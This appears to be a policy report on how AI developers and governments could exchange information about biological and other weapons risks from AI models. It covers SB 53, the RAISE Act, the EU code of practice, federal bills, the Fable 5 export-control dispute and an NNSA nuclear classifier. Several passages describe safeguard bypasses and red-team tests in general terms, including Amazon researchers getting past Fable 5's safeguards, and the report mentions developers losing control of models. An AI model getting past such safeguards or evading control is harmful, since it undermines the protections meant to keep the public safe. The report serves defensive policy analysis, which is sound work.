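A user referral informs an agency about one person, while a report about a model can show what any user might be able to do, usually without naming anyone. Analysts revising step estimates need model reports more than referrals, because a new model can change the chances for everyone with access to it. So far, though, American lawmakers have mostly required developers to report harm after it happens.

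### What agencies need to know

Pre-release test results are the most useful, because the agency can revise its figures before the public can use the model. Analysts need details that published summaries tend to omit, such as who took part, whether there was a comparison group, which steps of an attack the test resembled, and how the model performed with its safeguards off. Developers can send the full results to a government testing body and a one-paragraph summary to ministers. The report should arrive a few weeks before release so that there is time to check the results.

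Results of safeguard tests are riskier to share. If testers needed six hours to get past a model's biology filters, that figure helps an analyst judge what a determined user could obtain, and it is of little use to an attacker. But the method they used could help an attacker, and only the developer's engineers, the government testers who will check the repair, and any other company whose model might have the same flaw need it. They need it within days.

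A developer may also change a model after release by connecting it to new tools or loosening its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks in August. The test results from launch then no longer describe what customers can get from the model. A short note to the testing body within a week or two is probably enough, unless the change takes the model over a capability threshold.

Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, is the most urgent incident to report. A stolen copy, like an open-weight model, runs outside the company's control. Police and counter-intelligence officers need to know within hours, even if the company can't yet say who took the weights. The first report could be just two sentences if it names the model and the highest capability threshold the model has reached.

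Incidents include attacks that a model helped with, serious safeguard failures and cases where a developer lost control of a model. Near misses also count as incidents, because successful biological attacks are too rare to learn much from. If people may already be ill, health and emergency services need to know at once, but threat analysts can wait a few days for a reliable account of the cause.

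### California's SB 53

The main American law in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours.

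The definition of an incident leaves out most of what a biological threat analyst would want to know. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a biological weapon counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A failed plot doesn't count, and neither would any of the five biological cases Anthropic published in September, because nobody was harmed.

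Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability also doesn't count as an incident. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, but it may remove passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone. A security agency may therefore receive only the published version, without the passage it would most want to read.

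SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a confidential capability report. It could give the state early warning about an unreleased model, though a summary could be very short.

Another of SB 53's exclusions matters particularly for biology. A model's output does not count as a catastrophic risk if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Much of the help that novices get from AI is public information, selected and explained for their situation, so a company could argue that such help falls outside the law even if a trial showed large uplift. Specialised biological design tools probably fall outside the law too, because it covers only models "designed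 for generality of output".

Reports go through California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the state emergency services office's reporting page (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The California Governor's Office (2026) describes the centre as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, so it is better suited to reports of stolen models than to reports of pathogens. The emergency services office or the attorney general may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so FBI biologists might never see them.

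The law lets employees responsible for assessing these risks report directly to a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company may not retaliate against them.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 requires the state to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but it doesn't require this for incident reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which should show whether companies have reported any.

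### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to SB 53.

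The New York and California laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Their largest difference is the deadline for disclosing an incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has wide powers to make rules. The office could ask for much more useful information than the law's minimum, which is a date, a short plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. But because it is part of a financial regulator, it will have to hire or borrow people who understand biology.

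The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national regulators. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

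Companies that sign agree to give the AI Office a detailed report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes the results of tests for biological and chemical risks, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if those reasons are no longer convincing, for example because a safeguard turns out to be weaker than expected. European regulators therefore receive roughly the information a threat analyst needs, which is more than the public summary California's regulators receive.

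The code's deadlines also depend on the type of incident. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Suppose a company learned on a Monday morning in 2027 that someone had used its model to carry out a deadly attack that was now over. It would have to report to New York by Thursday, to the AI Office by Thursday of the following week, and to California by the Tuesday after that.

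EU law protects the confidentiality of companies' submissions but leaves national security to the member states. Neither the AI Act nor the code of practice establishes a process for the AI Office to pass information to intelligence services or police. A company's report to the AI Office could therefore describe exactly which steps of a biological attack a model makes easier without affecting any country's threat assessment.

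### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so its future depends mainly on Congress. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The California Governor's Office said in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened to pre-empt laws that protect the public, including those on frontier models. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to do so since the order.

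Congress could override state reporting laws by passing a federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. Its stated targets include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Congress has not passed either proposal, so SB 53 remains in force.

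California added to its rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, one of which requires a state register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Newsom also told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Audits could make developers' reports more reliable, but auditing alone would not get those reports to a security agency.

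### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

Some information already reaches security agencies because companies choose to share it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The department has since told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as biological weapons, and to work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. A worrying test result could therefore plausibly reach the people who write threat assessments, but no law requires a company to provide the model.

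Britain's AISI also relies on cooperation. Its experts contribute to MI5's new AI threat centre, so its results can reach the security service unusually directly. AISI tests safeguards as well as capabilities, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Some of those reports led to fixes.

Voluntary testing has an advantage over a written report because government scientists can use the model themselves, try it without its safeguards and ask the company's engineers why it failed. A company legally required to report would probably have its lawyers write the report, and they would have good reason to keep it short. But a voluntary arrangement covers only willing companies, and it is weakest when a release is urgent and the results are bad. A company can then shorten the testing period or release the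 model before the testers have finished.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met President Trump to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

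None of these deadlines is for reporting to a security agency. An auditor could still help by checking whether a company follows its own rules for testing and escalation. The timetable is odd because the companies are supposed to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An audit will also reveal little about biological risk unless the standards require the auditor to examine it.

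### Bills before Congress

In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help non-experts develop weapons, according to THE Journal's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024). The department never finalized the rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

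The closest current equivalent is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), a bill that Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover, based on their abilities or other thresholds. Developers would have seven days to report, among other things, abilities that could seriously help people seeking chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report stolen model weights and credible attempts to steal them. Penalties could reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

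The bill would also require developers to report near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by luck, such as "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". If a safeguard failed and a curious student received help that a terrorist could have used, the company might have to report it. The table applies three sets of rules to hypothetical events, assuming that the House bill has become law and covers the model.

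| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that an unreleased model could help novices make a weapon | Public summary by release | Model report to the AI Office, normally by release | Report within 7 days |
| Thieves copy the weights, but cause no injuries | No incident report | Report within 5 days | Report within 7 days |
| A safeguard fails, and a user gets dangerous help but never acts on it | No incident report | Updated model report if the failure undermines the company's case for safety | Report within 7 days if only luck prevented serious harm |
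| An attacker kills 60 people with expert-level help from a model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Report within 10 days | Report within 7 days, or sooner if the danger continues |

H.R. 9477 would also let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies and the police, who would have to follow the same confidentiality rules. No government could use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This ban is presumably meant to stop companies from hiding bad news. But the bill also lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security. If the only way to prevent the risk were to restrict the model, a company could argue in court that the ban forbids the restriction, and the government could reply that the national security provision allows it. Congress would do well to resolve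 this conflict before an emergency.

PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists the bill as introduced, with no roll-call votes and two Democratic cosponsors who joined in August.

The FRONTIER Act is broader. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary at Commerce would receive incident reports, and large developers would also report catastrophic risk arising from their models. The largest would have to hire independent verifiers and give them access to unredacted records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents, down from 15 days in the June draft, and that three of the four types of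 incident require no harm. Theft of model weights would therefore be reportable before it led to any harm. But the summary names no intelligence agency among the recipients, and the bill keeps an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

A third House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model after consulting the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The department would find it hard to use that power well without reports on model capabilities.

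In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan biology bills then before Congress: the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the Scale Biology Act. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reports the company's view that the bills would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. EFE's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) describes them as covering defensive technology as well as the risks.

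The names of the first two match 2025 recommendations from a congressional commission on biotechnology, which called for technical standards to make biological data usable by AI and for a national network of such data. Nothing in the news coverage suggests that any of the three would require developers to report their models' capabilities. Better data could speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection, but it could also improve biological design tools in general, which would give agencies more to assess. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act's independent evaluators, which it announced at the same time, is more relevant to reporting.

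Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

### The case for a duty to report

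Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, complains that no federal rule requires developers to report dangerous biological capabilities. When Moran's office introduced H.R. 9477, it said that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn about incidents. An agency can read what Anthropic chooses to publish about Mythos, but it has no right to the same information from a company that publishes less. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or complete enough to protect the public.

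Supporters also argue that tests before release cannot catch everything. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who calls such testing "important" but "not enough" and wants a system for reporting adverse events as well. Medicine regulators do both, because some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug. The comparison is imperfect for biological weapons, where the aim is to act before anyone is harmed, but it fits safeguard failures and near misses quite well.

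A common format would also help analysts compare models from different companies. Every developer would have to state the type of user, the step tested, the comparison group and the safeguards in place. At present, an agency has to work out whether one company's "highly capable" means the same as another's "CB-1".

### Cost, leaks, capture and box-ticking

Filing a report looks inexpensive for companies of this size, especially since SB 53 accepts a system card that the company was going to publish anyway. The greater burden falls on the few people who understand both biology and the model, because they may still be trying to fix the problem when a 72-hour deadline arrives. Several regimes with different forms and deadlines add to that burden, an objection that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made to California's audit laws. California and New York can each reduce this duplication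 by accepting compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own.

A more serious objection is that the reports could leak. A government file describing which models give the most help with biological attacks, and how their safeguards have failed, would be very valuable to a hostile state or a terrorist group. H.R. 9477 would require Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most urgent reports within 48 hours. Those members could do their jobs with a paragraph on the danger and the response. The technical details should stay on a secure system at a single specialist office, and the first report should leave out how a safeguard was bypassed.

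Critics also worry, with some evidence, about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to constrain them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules that include incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company's request for a rule doesn't prove the rule is bad, and a reporting duty keeps out competitors much less than a licence would. The greater danger is a definition of a reportable incident so narrow that companies rarely have to report anything, as in SB 53's treatment of stolen weights.

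The hardest problem to solve may be reports that meet the legal requirements but contain little useful information. A company could comply with California's rules by filing a date and a few plain sentences, which would not give an analyst enough to revise a step estimate. Harsh penalties might make this worse, because a developer that must report what it "reasonably believes" about a model's abilities has a reason not to run tests that could reveal something alarming. The duty to report would therefore have to come with a duty to test, preferably with CAISI or another outside body choosing some of the tests.

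On balance, a narrow federal reporting duty seems justified. It could require developers to report stolen weights, models that cross a biological capability threshold, and safeguard failures that gave many users access to dangerous help. Developers would report theft within a day. For the other two, they would send a short notice within three days and the full evidence within a month. The office that received the reports would need biologists with security clearances and a duty to pass relevant findings to the agencies that assess biological threats. H.R. 9477 comes closest to this proposal, but it would only permit the sharing of those findings, not require it.

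## Giving developers threat information from government

An AI developer that doesn't know what attackers want, or where they usually fail, has to guess what to test and what to block. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that developers need the government's biological threat information to build meaningful safeguards, just as agencies need access to commercial models to understand them. It calls for threat information to move in both directions, as it already does in cyber security.

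### What developers lack

Tests are expensive, so no company can test its model on every step of every kind of attack. Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial covered just one sequence of laboratory tasks. If an agency tells a company that recent plotters mostly failed to obtain materials, the company can test whether its model helps with acquisition, which will teach it more than another virology exam.

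Threat information also helps a company decide which flagged conversations to read. Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter flags 50,000 biology conversations a month, spread evenly over 20 topics, and reviewers have time to read 5,000. Without guidance, they read a tenth of the flags on each topic. If an agency tells them that violent groups are interested in two of the topics, they can read every flag on those two. But they would then read nothing on the other 18, and could miss a threat there if the tip were wrong. Reading 4,000 flags on the two topics and 1,000 on the rest would be safer.

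Agencies may also know something about the user. When Claude drafted a grant application for orthopoxvirus research, Anthropic could see that the laboratory was associated with a state, but not whether it had ever worked on weapons. An intelligence service might have known, or had good reason to think the laboratory was harmless.

### Why agencies hold back

Agencies protect their sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques that supply their intelligence. If only three members of a group have discussed using a chatbot for a particular task, and the chatbot then starts refusing it, the group may conclude that one of the three is an informer.

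The information can also be dangerous in itself, because a list of the steps that worry a government partly shows what might work. Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that nonproliferation and export control laws forbid governments and companies from sharing information that could help spread weapons. A company that passes a controlled finding to the wrong person risks civil penalties or prosecution, so it is safer to stay silent. Many AI researchers in American companies are foreign nationals, and under US rules, even discussing controlled information with them can count as an export.

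Giving good intelligence to only some companies can also favour them over their rivals, because they can build filters that block harmless research less often, and customers will notice the difference. Briefing several rivals together avoids this but can raise antitrust concerns. Hersman, who once directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks careful design can address both problems, and cites a 2014 statement by the two American competition authorities as a precedent.

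Cyber security has had similar trouble for years. MSSP Alert, a trade news site, reports that GAO asked 21 organisations in 2023 about obstacles to sharing cyber threat information. Thirteen named limited sharing of classified or sensitive material, the same number that named a lack of money.

### Summaries, briefings and secret tests

The easiest method is an unclassified summary. Analysts put a "tear line" in a classified report and, below it, write a version that leaves out the source and the most sensitive details. For example, the classified part might say that an informant in a named group has seen two members ask a chatbot how to acquire materials. The part below the line might say only that small groups without trained biologists are seeking help with acquisition. A company can act on this summary, but it can't judge how reliable the claim is or ask about the two users.

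The US Treasury already shares cyber threat intelligence with financial firms. One of its offices takes information that the department's intelligence analysts have verified, rewrites it at an unclassified level and sends it to the firms, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

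Briefings for cleared staff can include much more. According to the same report, DHS authorised 396 clearances for sharing cyber threat information with private companies in 2024, while the FBI began processing only 19, seven of which were still awaiting a decision when the inspectors reported. The FBI can also give someone short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated background check. That would suit an urgent warning about a biological plot, when a company can't wait months for a clearance.

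Hersman expects the number of people with security clearances at AI companies to remain small, partly because only US citizens qualify, and suggests also giving one-time briefings to others who need a particular secret. A briefed employee who wants to change a filter can't tell the engineers why, so each company needs a few cleared people senior enough to order such a change, or delay a release, without fully explaining it.

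Systems for sharing classified information are also expensive. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency stopped sharing classified threat indicators because it judged that the successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. Those systems had to handle a constant stream of technical data. Biological threats should produce far fewer messages, so a secure meeting room and a few regular visitors might be enough.

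An agency can avoid handing over secrets by testing the model itself. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the company believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment. Government experts could ask secret questions and compare the answers with secret facts without showing either to Anthropic's engineers.

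A test result can be as sensitive as the test question. If an agency reports only that the model failed, the engineers don't know what to fix, but explaining the failure may reveal which of the model's statements were correct. NNSA and Anthropic avoided this problem by building a filter together.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

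NNSA couldn't release its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over users' conversations, so they then checked the classifier with artificial prompts. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate both dangerous and harmless prompts and ran them through the classifier. NNSA compared the scores with the correct labels and sent back comments, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

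The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. Of about 300 prompts, then, only around 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would raise 30,000 false alarms per million, but would still have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

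The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers. This was a fair test because they did not know it was running, but Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real user who was planning something harmful.

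The project still achieved its aim, because a weapons agency helped build a working safeguard without seeing private conversations or sharing its own secrets with the company. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, so that other developers could copy it.

### What would work for biology

The procedure would carry over to biology almost unchanged. Government biologists could test a model in a secure setting, turn their findings into a list of indicators they could share, and check a company's classifier on artificial conversations. The second stage of review would be even more useful in biology, where a single question reveals little.

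The list would be much harder to write for biology than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons design is a narrow subject that governments have kept secret since the 1940s, and students of reactor engineering rarely need it. Biologists publish most of their work openly, and vaccine researchers use many of the same methods as someone making a weapon. A biological classifier that caught 95 percent of dangerous requests would probably also block a lot of good science, as Fable 5's biology blocks did before Anthropic loosened them.

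Biology also has no agency with the authority that NNSA has on nuclear weapons. NNSA's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so their experts know which details matter. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969, and its remaining expertise is scattered among defence laboratories, health agencies, the FBI and universities. These experts would disagree more often than NNSA's about which conversations are dangerous. One way to handle this is to have several of them label each artificial conversation separately, and use their disagreements to decide which requests need a human reviewer.

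If a nuclear filter misses a request, the person who learns the secret still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Biological materials are easier to obtain, so fewer strong barriers remain when a biological filter misses a request. A biological filter would also need more frequent updates, because knowledge of biology changes faster than knowledge of bomb physics.

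A list of biological threat indicators should therefore probably rely less on topics and more on combinations, such as hostile talk along with a practical request, or a stated affiliation that doesn't match the work. Agencies know a good deal about how hostile people behave, and behavioral indicators reveal less than topics do about how to make a weapon.

### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cyber security. Three days later a US export control order led the company to switch both off for everyone. The dispute was about hacking, but it shows what can happen when a government wants to warn a developer about a model and has no agreed way to do so.

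Some of the facts are undisputed. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner that also develops its own models, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive phoned the treasury secretary about it on 11 June. The next evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access altogether.

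Government officials describe Anthropic as careless and then uncooperative. Fortune (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. The Decoder also reports the complaint that the company didn't wait for a clearinghouse planned under a June executive order, which could have approved the release.

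Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. The White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without any such threat. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new order.

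Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything and says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company says Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down, and no details of the threat, in a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours that morning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

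They also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of the more powerful model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the technique on older and weaker models, many found the same software flaws, and every one it tried could write the single demonstration attack. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but other experts can check this sort of claim. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

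On the evidence so far, the company has the stronger argument about the danger. The government has a reasonable complaint about the timing of the release, and outsiders can't tell who behaved worse on the phone. A simple procedure would have made that question much less important. It would name the person who receives a warning, require written evidence, give both sides a day or two to reproduce the problem, and specify who decides how serious it is.

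Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. The draft scale is based on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is close to uplift and would suit biology well. A company shouldn't score its own model alone, so a government tester could provide a second opinion.

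A similar dispute about biology would be harder to settle. Anthropic could run Amazon's technique on other models and compare the results. The evidence for a biological warning might be a secret judgement about which step has been stopping attackers, and nobody could safely test that judgement by carrying out the step. The company would need someone with a security clearance to read the evidence the same day. Meanwhile, it could send all biology requests to a weaker model instead of shutting down the whole service.

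Anthropic promised afterwards to give officials earlier access to new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". None of these promises obliges officials to give Anthropic better evidence next time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which was allowed only a limited preview of GPT-5.6 that month, also objected, saying that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default.

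### What the cyber law achieved

The United States tried to solve a similar problem with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up a voluntary system for companies and agencies to exchange signs of a cyber attack, such as the address of a malicious website. Companies that share information under the Act are protected from liability and antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from public disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In return, companies must remove personal details that don't relate to the threat.

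GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that the law has helped, because organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share such information. Recent reviews by inspectors general found no case of anyone sharing personal information in violation of the Act. The main automated system's record has been much less steady, as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) shows year by year.

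| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024. The volume of information collapsed in 2022 because a single federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped sharing. It had nearly recovered by 2024, mainly because one private cyber security platform joined that March and contributed more than 8 million of the year's 10.3 million items. The number of items shared is therefore a poor measure of whether a sharing system is working well.

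It also gives little evidence of whether the messages are useful. The inspectors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found the system useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it would have been unlikely to reply. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or nearly $10,000 for each participant in 2024.

The law's future is uncertain. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes a retroactive extension that President Trump signed in February 2026. The current extension expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing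 law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to bar officials from pressuring social media companies over speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) suggests that the decision may fall to the new Congress in January. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber intelligence, says in the article that he has seen little change so far among existing members, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new companies from joining.

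The Act would do little for biology even if Congress made it permanent. It protects companies that share information about threats to computer systems, and a user asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't that kind of threat. It doesn't specifically address AI either. Congress could write similar protections for biological threat information, but copying the automated system would be a mistake, because a biological warning usually needs a specialist to interpret it, while a computer can block a bad web address without understanding it.

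### Who should run the channel

Hersman proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center, where government analysts and company experts would work on classified information together, starting with biology. It would share threat data every day, run secret tests of AI models, judge whether new information is too dangerous to release and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman bases the proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several American agencies under rules that protect US citizens and residents. Companies would help to govern the centre and could lend it staff.

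To win companies' trust, Hersman would bar anyone from using shared information to punish them, and would keep the centre separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. Companies would report suspicious patterns and dangerous prompts but not identifiable user records. Those limits are sensible, but if an agency is watching a violent group and one of its members has an account with a company, the centre couldn't match the two. It would still need a quick way to hand such cases to the FBI under the normal rules for user referrals.

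The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. The government could create one quickly by giving the job to an existing office. The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center would have been the natural choice for biology, but its parent body plans to divide up the centre's work. The institute also suggests a reserve of vetted experts the government could call up when needed, which would ease the shortage of biologists who understand AI.

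Hersman cites two other think tanks that support sharing in principle. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for giving national security intelligence to leading developers, and the Center for a New American Security's *Prepared not Paralyzed* recommends expanding information-sharing with the AI industry. Several kinds of organization could carry out either proposal.

CAISI already tests models and knows the companies' engineers, so it could start soonest. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable. A company might hesitate to discuss a weakness with CAISI if another part of the department could use the information to shut down its product. CAISI also works mainly with unclassified material and has no sources inside violent groups.

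The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite problem. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities. This sharing helps when a user refused by one company tries another, or when the same method of bypassing safeguards works on several models. But the forum can't grant security clearances, and agencies are unlikely to trust an industry body with secrets. Companies outside the forum also have no right to the information members share.

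The remaining option is for agencies to keep making separate deals with companies, as NNSA did with Anthropic. These can work very well for the two parties, but each new company has to negotiate its own, and an agency with limited staff will naturally choose the largest companies. The ratings below are rough judgements.

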